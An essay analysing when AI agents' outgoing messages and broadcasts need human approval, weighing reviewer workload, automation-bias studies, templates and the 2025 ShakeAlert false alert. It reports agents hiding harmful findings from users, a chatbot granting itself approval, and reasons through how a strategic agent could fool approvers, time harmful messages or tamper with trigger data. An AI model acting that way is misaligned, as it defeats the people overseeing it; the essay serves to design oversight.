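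Compulsory approval takes a lot of staff time when outages are small and frequent. An electricity company with 10,000 local faults a year might need to send three notices about each one to a few dozen homes: one when the power fails, one with a repair time and one when the power returns. At two minutes each, approving these 30,000 notices would take 1,000 hours a year. The work would also come in bursts. A storm that caused 500 faults in one night would create more than 16 hours of approvals for the first notices alone, when the control room was already at its busiest.

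Few companies would accept having to approve every notice, and they wouldn't need to. Ordinary software already sends such notices under fixed rules, without individual approval, when a sensor or an engineer reports a fault. Approval would be required when an agent wrote its own text or chose the recipients. In a storm, it might be enough for an engineer to approve the first notice and the rule for sending the rest.

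### Recalls

A few minutes of approval make almost no difference in a recall. An American car manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and then 60 days to notify the owners. A manager who spends half an hour reading the letter before it goes out uses about 0.03% of those 60 days.

The manufacturer also has to send NHTSA a draft of the recall letter at least five working days before mailing it. So a government agency already sees the letter, whose wording the rules partly prescribe, and this step alone takes far longer than any approval inside the company.

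Suppose the company has sold 100,000 cars with a defect that injures one person per million days of ownership. The cars would injure about six people over 60 days, compared with an expected 0.002 during the half hour the manager spends on the letter. Efforts to protect owners should therefore focus on shortening the 60 days. An agent might help by matching owners to vehicles and preparing the letters, neither of which requires permission to send them.

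Some recalls are more urgent. Parents may feed contaminated infant formula to a baby the same evening, so a company that knows about the contamination should warn them within hours. A half-hour wait for approval would then matter, though several managers will probably be awake to review the notice. They also have good reason to check the batch numbers, because if the notice names the wrong batch, parents will throw away safe formula and keep the contaminated tins.

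### Customer service

Customer service reverses all of this, because each answer is a separate text to approve. An approver who spends 30 seconds on each of 100,000 replies needs

$$100{,}000 \times 30 \text{ s} = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 833 \text{ hours}$$

or about 104 eight-hour shifts. A manager who takes ten minutes over a single broadcast to 100,000 people has spent six thousandths of a second per recipient. Per person reached, approving replies costs 5,000 times as much.

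The 833 hours are also a minimum, because they assume that a reply is always waiting when a reviewer is free. If 100,000 questions arrive evenly over a 30-day month, day and night, the company receives 139 an hour. One reviewer can manage 120, so the queue would keep growing. The company would need two reviewers on duty at all times, which takes 1,440 hours, or 180 shifts. Customers would then wait only about 45 seconds longer on average, including the review itself, so nearly all of the cost would be wages.

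Real companies handle volumes this large or larger. In February 2025 Salesforce, a business software company, reported that the agent on its help site had handled 380,000 conversations since October, and that only 2% had needed a person. Having a person check each conversation for 30 seconds would have taken about 3,170 hours.

Klarna, a payments company, said its AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, in early 2024, and did the work of 700 full-time employees. (By November 2025 it put the figure at 853.) Checking each conversation once for 30 seconds would have occupied about 120 people full time. But a conversation usually contains several replies, and compulsory approval would apply to each one before the customer saw it. With five replies per conversation, at 30 seconds each, Klarna would have needed about 600 reviewers, which would have cancelled most of the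 saving in staff.

A small company might still find compulsory approval acceptable. If an employee needs five minutes to write an answer and 30 seconds to approve one written by an agent, the agent saves 90% of that time. However, in 30 seconds the employee can read a short reply but can't look anything up.

A quick reading could easily have missed an error made by the AI support bot of Cursor, a coding tool. In April 2025, some users found that logging in on one machine logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to support, the bot's reply, signed "Sam", said that a subscription covered only one device as a security feature. No such policy existed. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other customers took it as an official change and announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised publicly and said that customers could use several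 machines. A recent change meant to make logins more secure had apparently caused the logouts.

Public accounts of the case centre on one reply. But when a fault logs out many customers, many of them ask the same question, and the bot could give each of them the same false answer. Separate replies can then resemble a broadcast. The answer was polite, clear and quite plausible, so a reviewer would have caught the error only by knowing that Cursor had no such policy.

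A company can look for repeated errors much more cheaply by checking a sample of replies after they have gone out. If staff read a share *s* of the replies at random and the same false answer has gone to *k* customers, the chance that they have seen it at least once is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If a company reads 1% of its replies, it has a 95% chance of seeing a repeated wrong answer by the time about 300 customers have received it. For 100,000 replies a month, that takes a little over eight hours, compared with 833 hours to read them all. A few hundred customers may get the wrong answer first, but the company knows who they are and can write to each of them. Sampling is much less likely to catch an error that occurs only once, so the company mostly has to rely, as Cursor did, on the customer to complain.

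Reviewing a sample of sent messages would be a poor safeguard for a broadcast, because all the copies go out together and the company could find an error only after sending it to everyone. Sampling also depends on the reviewer recognising a false answer on sight.

### Whether replies count as mass communication

How much reviewing time compulsory approval would take depends mostly on what counts as mass communication. Suppose a company sends 100,000 replies and four broadcasts a month. Twenty of its answers, on matters such as a price rise or a current fault, each go to more than 1,000 customers. A reviewer spends 30 seconds on an individual reply and ten minutes on a message meant for many people.

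| What needs approval | Texts to approve each month | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts only | 4 | 40 minutes |
| Broadcasts and widely repeated answers | 24 | 4 hours |
| Every outgoing message | 100,004 | 834 hours |

People who object that human approval would make agents useless are usually thinking of cases like the bottom row, while those who consider it a trivial precaution are probably thinking of the top row. Both can be right about the burden, and a policy that only requires approval for "external communications at scale" doesn't specify which kind of communication it covers.

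The middle row covers cases like Cursor's. The reviewer approves the statement that many customers will receive, such as the rule about devices or the expected repair time, and the agent can then use it in as many replies as it needs. Individual replies still go out without approval. However, somebody has to notice that an answer is becoming common, and a few hundred customers may have received it by then.

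Personalised broadcasts are harder to classify. Suppose an agent writes to 100,000 customers on its own initiative and words every letter differently, as the AI Village agents did on a smaller scale at Christmas. Approving those letters one at a time takes the same 833 hours as approving replies, even though nobody asked for them. The company can avoid nearly all of that work by sending everyone the same text. If it insists on 100,000 different letters, it gives the agent wide discretion over what to tell people who never wrote in, and approval takes so long because there is so much to check.

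The boundary between replies and broadcasts also needs a time limit. An agent that answers a customer an hour later is plainly replying. If it writes about a new product to everyone who contacted the company last year, it is broadcasting, whatever the subject line. WhatsApp's 24-hour window is arbitrary but easy for software to enforce. Without a time limit, a company that wanted to avoid approval could call almost any campaign a reply.

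## How well people review what an automated system proposes

An approval requirement prevents only the bad messages that the approver stops. Suppose the water company's agent has drafted a notice to 40,000 homes and the duty manager has to accept or reject it. The manager may have approved the last twenty drafts without finding a fault, and sees only what the approval screen shows. In recent studies, people in a similar position caught between about one in twenty and almost nine in ten errors.

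### What reaches the approver

Some errors are visible in the draft, such as a wrong phone number. Errors in the recipient list are much harder to spot. A manager who spends 12 seconds on each address can compare 50 addresses with the map of the pipes in ten minutes. If 1% of the listed homes get their water from another reservoir, the chance that at least one of them is among the 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Checking the listed addresses can't reveal homes that the agent left out. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, similarly reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the reader has to notice that something is absent.

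An approval screen may also show an instruction without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt displayed a command but not what the command would do. An approval screen for a broadcast would have the same fault if it showed a database query but no map of the homes selected.

Sometimes the agent has seen a fact that the approver hasn't. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where one page contained a fact about a person that made the requested action harmful. Agents built on a DeepSeek model always received that page when it lay on the path of the task, yet 39% to 87% of their runs ended in the harmful action. In three sets of runs, agents went ahead without telling the user about the problem 77%, 50% and 15% of the time, so a person approving only the final step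 would have seen nothing to object to. Agents went ahead and mentioned the problem less than 2% of the time.

Software practitioners describe a similar gap. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Participants understood agents mainly through outputs, changes and logs, and were less sure how an agent had reached a decision or used their data.

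As a remedy, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends showing the approver the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. By contrast, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Current models are persuasive enough that they could presumably talk a human approver into one too. It is probably safer to give the manager the laboratory report and the pipe map without the agent's argument for sending.

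### How many errors people catch

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

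Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher rate among people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel, in which 7 of its 18 actions exceeded what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Only 4 of them stopped the assistant from phoning the airport, though some may have been glad for it to call. But 27 stopped it from posting publicly that they were travelling, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to a broadcast.

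People can do better still when they expect errors. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes by about 88%, from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone correcting such notes often finds mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers had only one to find among dozens of harmless prompts.

A duty manager may well do better than 13.6%. The testers had nothing at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces manual approval. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that suited their expertise, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the general public switched to an AI's wrong answer 9.0%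 of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, so an expert approver may also turn down good drafts.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants used AI suggestions to extract emissions figures from company reports. They were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort. If a manager can approve a notice with one click but must write a report to reject it, more bad notices will go out.

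Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. It missed 116, and people caught 6 of them, or about 5%. A company could screen drafts with software first, so that a human reviewer would add only the catches the software missed. The 5% figure may not apply to broadcasts, because a duty manager may know which homes a reservoir feeds and a general-purpose checker probably doesn't.

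Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, criticised reliance on human reviewers well before these experiments. In 2022 Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. According to the summary in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), Green argued that such oversight mainly produces compliance on paper and shifts blame to whoever clicked "confirm". Green wanted agencies to provide evidence that people could oversee algorithms before relying on them to do so.

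*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Lawmakers still rely on human oversight as a safeguard, for instance in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *Data Governance* lists conditions that would make oversight more than a formality, including training on cases known to be wrong and assurance that overriding the system won't damage the reviewer's career.

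### What acceptance rates measure

By Anthropic's count in August 2026, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article put the figure at 93%. These rates don't measure what share of bad commands users catch, although people often quote them as proof that nobody reads the prompts. If one command in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. In the file study, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent approve everything automatically.

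Experienced users more often let an agent act without approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports from Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Part of that rise may be users adjusting the default settings to their taste, according to the study's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. They seem to be replacing approval with watching. This makes sense for a half-hour coding task, but nobody can usefully interrupt a broadcast that reaches 40,000 phones in 40 seconds.

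Reviewers who keep approving individual pieces of work may also look less closely over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study did not measure its quality directly. Still, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which looks more like fading attention than well-founded trust.

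Weber and Taneja acknowledge that their promotion rules have the same weakness. Salerno and colleagues also warn that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

### What current products ask before sending a message

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to grant it in advance. But in agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, users could not set permissions at all. The agent freely opened Gmail there, although the same action needed permission in chat mode, so a rule about email protected the user in only one of the two modes.

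In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model decide on approval without telling the user, and in one case the chatbot created an email draft this way. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is harmless until somebody sends it, and Michael and Roesner don't report any email being sent without approval. But users could stop these hidden decisions only by withdrawing the agent's access to the tool. OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic reviewer, but it is off by default, and users who turn it on can turn it off again at any time.

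Anthropic has since moved further from manual approval. Its auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October the company said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, such as those that are irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The check also depends on what the user authorised, so if someone tells the agent to write to every customer, that instruction could be the only human decision before the emails go out. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

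AWS's guidance for companies that build their own agents classes external communications as higher-risk operations, alongside financial transactions and data deletion, and asks for stricter approval than for ordinary changes. If nobody answers an approval request in time, the system should normally block the action. AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations, but says higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for them or need periodic reconfirmation. None of these rules depends on the number of recipients, so an email to one supplier would apparently be treated the same as an email to 40,000 households.

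### What an approval is worth

The value of having a person approve a message is roughly

$$V = p\,c\,H - (D + R)$$

where *p* is the chance that the message is bad, *c* is the share of bad messages the approver stops, *H* is the harm a bad message would do, *D* is the cost of the delay and *R* is the cost of the approver's time.

Suppose the water company wants to tell 40,000 homes that it will shut off their supply next Tuesday. The agent gets one notice in a thousand wrong, and a wrong date costs each home £5, so *H* is £200,000. The manager spends ten minutes reviewing the notice, at £1 a minute. Delay does no harm here, though in an emergency it could outweigh everything else. Now suppose the agent instead answers 40,000 separate questions, with the same error rate and £5 of harm per wrong answer, and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each reply. The prices are invented, but the catch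 rates come from the studies above.

| Share of bad messages stopped | Value of approving one broadcast | Value of approving 40,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | £0 | −£19,990 |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | £17 | −£19,973 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants) | £109 | −£19,881 |
| 88% (correcting medical notes) | £166 | −£19,824 |

The expected harm is £200 in both cases. Reviewing the broadcast costs £10, so it is worthwhile if the manager catches more than one error in twenty. Reviewing the replies costs £20,000, which is more than it could save even if the manager caught every error. Reviewing a single reply costs 50p and prevents at most half a penny of expected harm. At the catch rate in Yan's experiment, reviewing each reply would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than about £840 of harm.

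Wrong medical advice can easily do that much harm, so doctors have good reason to check AI-drafted replies to patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which suggests that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. Doctors also don't accept whatever the AI offers. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts, though the system also drafted replies to many messages that nobody answered.

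The formula omits good messages that the approver rejects. People in Yan's study who had to review every action blocked 5.9% of the actions the task required. If the water manager rejected good notices at the same rate, and each rejection led to another ten-minute review, the average cost would be 59p per broadcast. But if rejected notices never went out, and each genuine notice was worth £1 to each home, the average loss would be £2,360 per broadcast, far more than approval could save. A company therefore needs a quick way to correct and resubmit a rejected draft.

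It also treats the error rate as fixed, but a strategic agent would respond to the chance of failure. Take the agent that could gain 200*v* from misusing a broadcast and would lose future trust worth 99*v*. If the approver stops a share *c* of such attempts, and the agent loses that trust either way, its expected gain is (1 − *c*) × 200*v*, which falls below 99*v* once *c* exceeds 50.5%. An approver as alert as Yan's participants would deter the agent, but one like Anthropic's testers would not. However, a strategic agent would write the message most likely to get past the approver, so the approver would probably catch a smaller share of these attempts than of ordinary mistakes.

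### Whether rare requests keep people alert

One possible conclusion from these results is that requiring approval for every outgoing message would weaken the check on the few that could do great harm, because frequent prompts make people accept automatically. The evidence for automatic acceptance is fairly good. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell by about two thirds over a session, and Yu's reviewers commented less as they approved more. AWS gives its customers the same warning.

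The other conclusion is that a person who is asked to approve only broadcasts will stay alert. This would favour a narrow approval requirement, but the evidence for this conclusion is indirect and mixed. None of these studies tested someone who approves a handful of mass messages a year.

Two of Anthropic's figures count in favour of human review. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read some things before approving them. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous one. Reviewers also do better when they are fresher, but even early in a session their catch rate for commands was only 17%.

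Yan's experiment is a more direct comparison, and it doesn't support the idea. In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions itself and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. These 44 people saw far fewer harmless prompts than those asked to approve every action, but they approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40%. A third group set their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, but this figure isn't strictly comparable because their rules had already filtered some out. Cutting prompts from 18 to 10 in a session of about eleven minutes is also a much smaller change than cutting them from hundreds a day to five a year.

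Reducing the number of prompts doesn't make errors more common among those that remain. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* recounts Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, which found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. A manager who reads five notices a year won't tire in that way. But if one notice in a thousand is wrong, the manager will see a bad one about once in 200 years and will reasonably expect the next draft to be fine.

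The seeded checks that Weber and Taneja recommend could help with this, and they would also measure the catch rate. If the company planted four faulty notices a year and a manager caught all twelve over three years, it could be 95% confident that the manager's catch rate was at least 78%. The software would have to block each planted notice even if the manager approved it, just as Anthropic's experiment never ran the dangerous command when someone approved it.

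## Pre-approved templates

A template is a message whose wording people fix in advance, with marked slots for details such as a place or a time. With one, a company can do most of its checking long before an emergency, when there is time to read slowly and consult a doctor or a translator. If the company also gives its agent a standing authorisation, the agent can fill in the template and send it at four in the morning without waking anyone to approve it.

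### Three slots and a thousand messages

People first write the text of each template, mark the slots, list the values each slot may take, and set the conditions for sending. The agent then chooses a template and a value for each slot. Software outside the model checks that these choices are on the lists and that the conditions are met, then either sends the message or refuses.

Suppose the water company's template reads: "Boil tap water in [district] before drinking it, until [time]. You can collect bottled water from [place]." If each of the three slots has ten permitted values, the agent can produce 1,000 messages. At ten seconds each, a reviewer could read them all in under three hours. It is quicker to read the text and the 30 values, then look for combinations that make no sense, such as a collection point 20 miles from the district. If the company allows only the two nearest points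 for each district, 200 messages remain.

The reviewer can confirm that the wording of every message is acceptable, but most of the messages will be false on any given day. If the laboratory finds bacteria in one district, 900 of the thousand messages name the wrong district.

Suppose a manager adds a 60-character slot where the agent can explain the reason in its own words. Using only lower-case letters and spaces, the agent could fill it in 27⁶⁰ ways, or about 10⁸⁶. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but "deliberately poisoned by the night engineer" is only 43 characters long. Nobody can review every possible entry in advance, and a tighter length limit barely helps.

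An open link is worse in one respect, because the page it leads to can be any length and can change after the message is sent. Even a link from an approved list is safe only if the agent can't edit the page.

If a template has no free text or open links, the most a strategic agent could gain from a betrayal is what it would gain by sending the worst permitted message at the worst moment. The company can therefore decide template by template whether the agent needs approval. Because a false all-clear is more dangerous than a false boil-water notice, the company might let the agent send boil-water notices on its own but require a manager's approval for every all-clear, however good the agent's record.

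### Business messages on WhatsApp

WhatsApp applies a looser version of this to businesses. A business submits a template, and Meta's review can take up to 24 hours, according to 360dialog's *Template Statuses*. Meta also sorts templates by purpose. Twilio's *Message template approvals and statuses* says that a service notice must relate to a transaction the customer began, such as by confirming or changing it, and that anything mixed with advertising counts as marketing. Twilio also lists formatting errors among the causes of rejection, including stray line breaks and slots numbered out of order.

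The slots in a template are its weak point, because the business fills them in when it sends the message, after Meta has approved the text around them. A sample in 360dialog's *Writing effective utility messages* has three slots, apparently for the customer's name, the date of a call and a login link. A company that used an agent would need its own list of permitted values and software to enforce it before a message reached WhatsApp.

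The business can still reply in its own words for 24 hours after a customer writes, and Meta restarts the 24 hours whenever the customer writes again. This is useful when someone with a home dialysis machine asks a question that no template covers.

It also leaves a way around the template. An agent could broadcast an approved notice that invites people to reply for details. At the 1.7% response rate of the campaign that texted American voters, a notice to 40,000 people would draw 680 replies, and the agent could then send those people any text for a day. It could send them all the same text, and Meta would not count those messages toward the company's sending limit. The company would have to close this gap itself by treating any reply the agent sends to many customers as a broadcast.

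Review can also take a day, which is too slow when a company needs new wording the same night. Spur, which sells software for WhatsApp, reports that some accounts can now skip approval when they answer a customer after the 24 hours have passed. Staff write an ordinary reply, and Meta matches it to a service template in the background. If that is right, the limit is now a software check that a new text is close enough to an approved one, which is much weaker than requiring wording that people have fixed.

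### Recall letters

American law prescribes part of the letter that a car manufacturer sends to owners about a safety defect. Under Part 577 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the letter must open by stating that the manufacturer is sending it in accordance with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. A prescribed sentence follows, stating that the manufacturer has decided that a safety defect exists, with blanks for the manufacturer's name and the vehicles affected.

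The manufacturer writes the rest itself, but the rules require it to describe the defect, explain the risk (including what might happen on the road), and tell owners how to get the repair. It may not suggest that there is no defect or that the defect is unrelated to safety.

A manufacturer has a motive to make a recall sound minor, so these rules deal with a sender whose interests may differ from the reader's. In that respect they are a closer precedent for a strategic agent than WhatsApp's rules against spam. Manufacturers that have written honest letters in the past must still use the required wording. They describe the defect in their own words, but the federal road safety agency sees a draft of the letter before it goes out.

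### Earthquake warnings with no approver

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, sends messages to millions of people without human approval. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it with universities and state governments. Seismic waves travel much more slowly than electronic signals, so instruments near where an earthquake starts can trigger a warning for people further away. The first alert can go out based on about one second of data, according to a Berkeley scientist quoted in ABC7 News's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*.

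The text of a ShakeAlert earthquake warning has no slots to fill in. A phone alert pictured in University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Seismological Laboratory and US Geological Survey planning ShakeAlert earthquake warning program* reads "Earthquake Detected! Drop, Cover, Hold On. Protect Yourself. - USGS ShakeAlert". Fixed conditions also determine who receives a warning. According to the State of California's *California Earthquake Early Warning*, the MyShake phone app warns people when the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5 and they can expect at least weak shaking. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which the government sends to phones without an app, require a magnitude of 5.0 and light shaking.

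Waiting for a person to approve an earthquake alert would defeat its purpose. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) examines the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino on 5 December 2024, when the system delivered about five million alerts. The longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on the place. If someone had taken one minute to approve the alert, it would have come too late in all of those places.

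People review earthquake reports on the USGS website after they are published automatically. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* shows that analysts cancelled several reports of non-existent earthquakes within 5 to 15 minutes. Analysts also made mistakes. In 2012 a duty seismologist looked at a report that placed an Oregon earthquake off California, and reissued it instead of deleting it. In 2020 an analyst saving data for a quality review accidentally released a false report of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake.

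### The false alert of 4 December 2025

On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025) puts the first message at 8:07. The system predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds later and light shaking in Reno after twelve. Phones sounded as far away as San Francisco, and SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada Appears to Have Been Fake* (2025) put the number of people alerted in Northern California in the millions.

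After the alert went out, staff who monitor the system around the clock checked the data and removed the earthquake from the USGS website, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, explained in FOX 10 Phoenix's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). At 8:45 the agency posted on X that the earthquake had not happened. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reports that the warning had led at least one television station to report the earthquake. The Berkeley team behind MyShake posted a statement at 9:55. Many of the people whose phones had sounded an alarm probably weren't following either account.

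ShakeAlert requires readings from at least four stations before it sends an alert. On that morning it had five, all of them wrong. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January, traced three of the false readings to faulty communications between Reno and the system's processing centres. The fourth station's seismometer had malfunctioned, and the fifth station, in a city, had picked up local noise. The processing software's safeguards against such signals weren't sufficient.

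*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) gives a probable origin for the alert. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had played a role. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said the station had disrupted data transmission and that the alert system should have discarded the bad readings.

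The four-station rule is a strong safeguard only if stations fail independently. Suppose each of five stations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading at a given moment. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least four coincide is about 5 in a trillion. Now suppose three of the stations share a data link that fails one time in a thousand, and a failure makes all three give false readings. One more false reading would then trigger an alert. The overall chance of a false alert rises to about 2 in a million, 400,000 times higher. A company that used three copies of one model to check each other's notices would have the same problem.

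Another safeguard relies on the system correcting its early errors. For five seconds, the system limits the first alert to within 100 km of the estimated epicentre. According to a USGS presentation, it first overestimated an earlier earthquake at magnitude 5.7 but had lowered the estimate to 4.9 by the time the limit lifted. On 4 December the estimate began at 5.9 and never changed, so waiting a few seconds would not have exposed the error.

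The system's operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations. Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, asked the agency how it checked unusual readings before warning the public. The preliminary January findings answered part of this. The agency said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping alerts extremely fast. These aims conflict to some extent, because the agency has found with its website that stricter quality standards also hold back reports of real earthquakes.

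In March 2026, the USGS's automatic detection system reported several more earthquakes in California that had not happened (SFist, *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out*, 2026). The reported magnitudes ranged from 3.2 to 3.8, below the threshold for public warnings, and no phones sounded.

### How good the record is

ShakeAlert's record before December 2025 was very good. Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, counted 95 events that the system rated at magnitude 4.5 or higher between October 2019 and September 2023. Of these, 94 were real earthquakes, although the system located six so inaccurately that they counted as false under its own definition. It produced no estimate for four other earthquakes, all at the edges of its coverage.

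Lux said after the false alert that it was the first warning the system had sent by mistake. The one event that wasn't an earthquake may not contradict this, because the system doesn't warn the public about every event it detects. It sent only 41 public alerts in those four years, so the false detection may never have reached anyone's phone.

MyShake's operators counted more than 170 real alerts between 2019 and the false one. After 170 alerts with no false ones, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was still 1.7%. At about 28 alerts a year, a rate that high would produce a false alert every two years, so the failure was well within the range consistent with the record.

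False alarms, as with the agent that reads laboratory results, are better measured by the number of days over which they occur. ShakeAlert sent one false public alert in roughly 2,240 days. Allowing for luck, the true rate could be as high as three false alerts every four years. Even that might be acceptable for a system that can give millions of people time to take cover.

There is some evidence that people forgive such errors. Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025), in *From fire to fault*, surveyed people about the alerts they received during the Los Angeles fires. The evacuation alert that went to the whole county by mistake had little effect on trust in Wireless Emergency Alerts. People were unhappiest when they had to evacuate and got a late alert or none. The survey covered only one disaster, and people might be less forgiving if false alerts became common.

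### Why a fixed algorithm is an imperfect model

ShakeAlert is good evidence that automatic broadcasts can be worth sending despite their errors, but weaker evidence about AI agents. Engineers can run recordings of old earthquakes through its algorithms and see what each version would have done. They can test an agent on old laboratory reports too, but a small change of wording in the next report may change the agent's answer.

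The two also fail for different reasons. ShakeAlert, which has no goals of its own, sent a false alert because its instruments and data links gave it bad readings. A strategic agent could wait to send a permitted message until it would do the most harm, such as an all-clear during a real contamination.

An agent may also be able to create the conditions that allow it to send a message. ShakeAlert can't tamper with a seismometer, but an agent with access to the laboratory's database might enter a failed test and then send a message about it. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent do this. So the company needs separate software to check the condition against data that the agent cannot change.

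This leaves the agent with little to do. If a failed test triggers the notice and a map of the pipes determines the district, an ordinary program can fill in the template and send it. An agent is more useful when the evidence is messy, for example when twenty callers describe an odd smell in different words. But no simple condition can confirm that a warning is justified in such cases, so the company is again relying on the agent's judgement. Templates still help, because an agent that misreads the calls can send only a notice that somebody has approved, but they do much less to stop it from sending one when no warning is justified.

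### What can go wrong with approved wording

A template slot can hold a permitted value that is wrong. On 24 August 2026 a private warning network in China told users that a magnitude 7.7 earthquake had struck Yibin, in Sichuan. The real magnitude was 4.7, so the earthquake released about 30,000 times less energy than a 7.7 would have. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the network's estimate was 7.7 after five seconds, 6.4 after six and 3.7 after seven. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the false alarm, but no list of permitted magnitudes would have, because a warning system has to be able to report a 7.7.

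A correct message can also go out at the wrong time. In October 2023, a widely publicised MyShake test scheduled for 10:19 a.m. woke people in California at 3:19 a.m. because its operators had mixed up time zones.

An agent can also choose the wrong template, as a person did in Hawaii in 2018 by picking the live missile alert during a drill. The most dangerous mistakes may come from confusing templates that look alike. In August 2014, officials in Toledo, Ohio, had to warn more than 400,000 people about a toxin from algae in the tap water. Boiling the water would have concentrated the toxin. An agent whose closest template was a boil-water notice could have sent clear, approved advice that made the water more dangerous.

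Repetition is easier to control. A template doesn't stop an agent from sending the same valid notice to the same homes every ten minutes until people switch off their alerts, but the software can enforce a limit, such as one notice per district every twelve hours, and refer any further notice to a manager. The manager has to be reachable, because the district might need different advice an hour later.

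### What people do when a warning lacks detail

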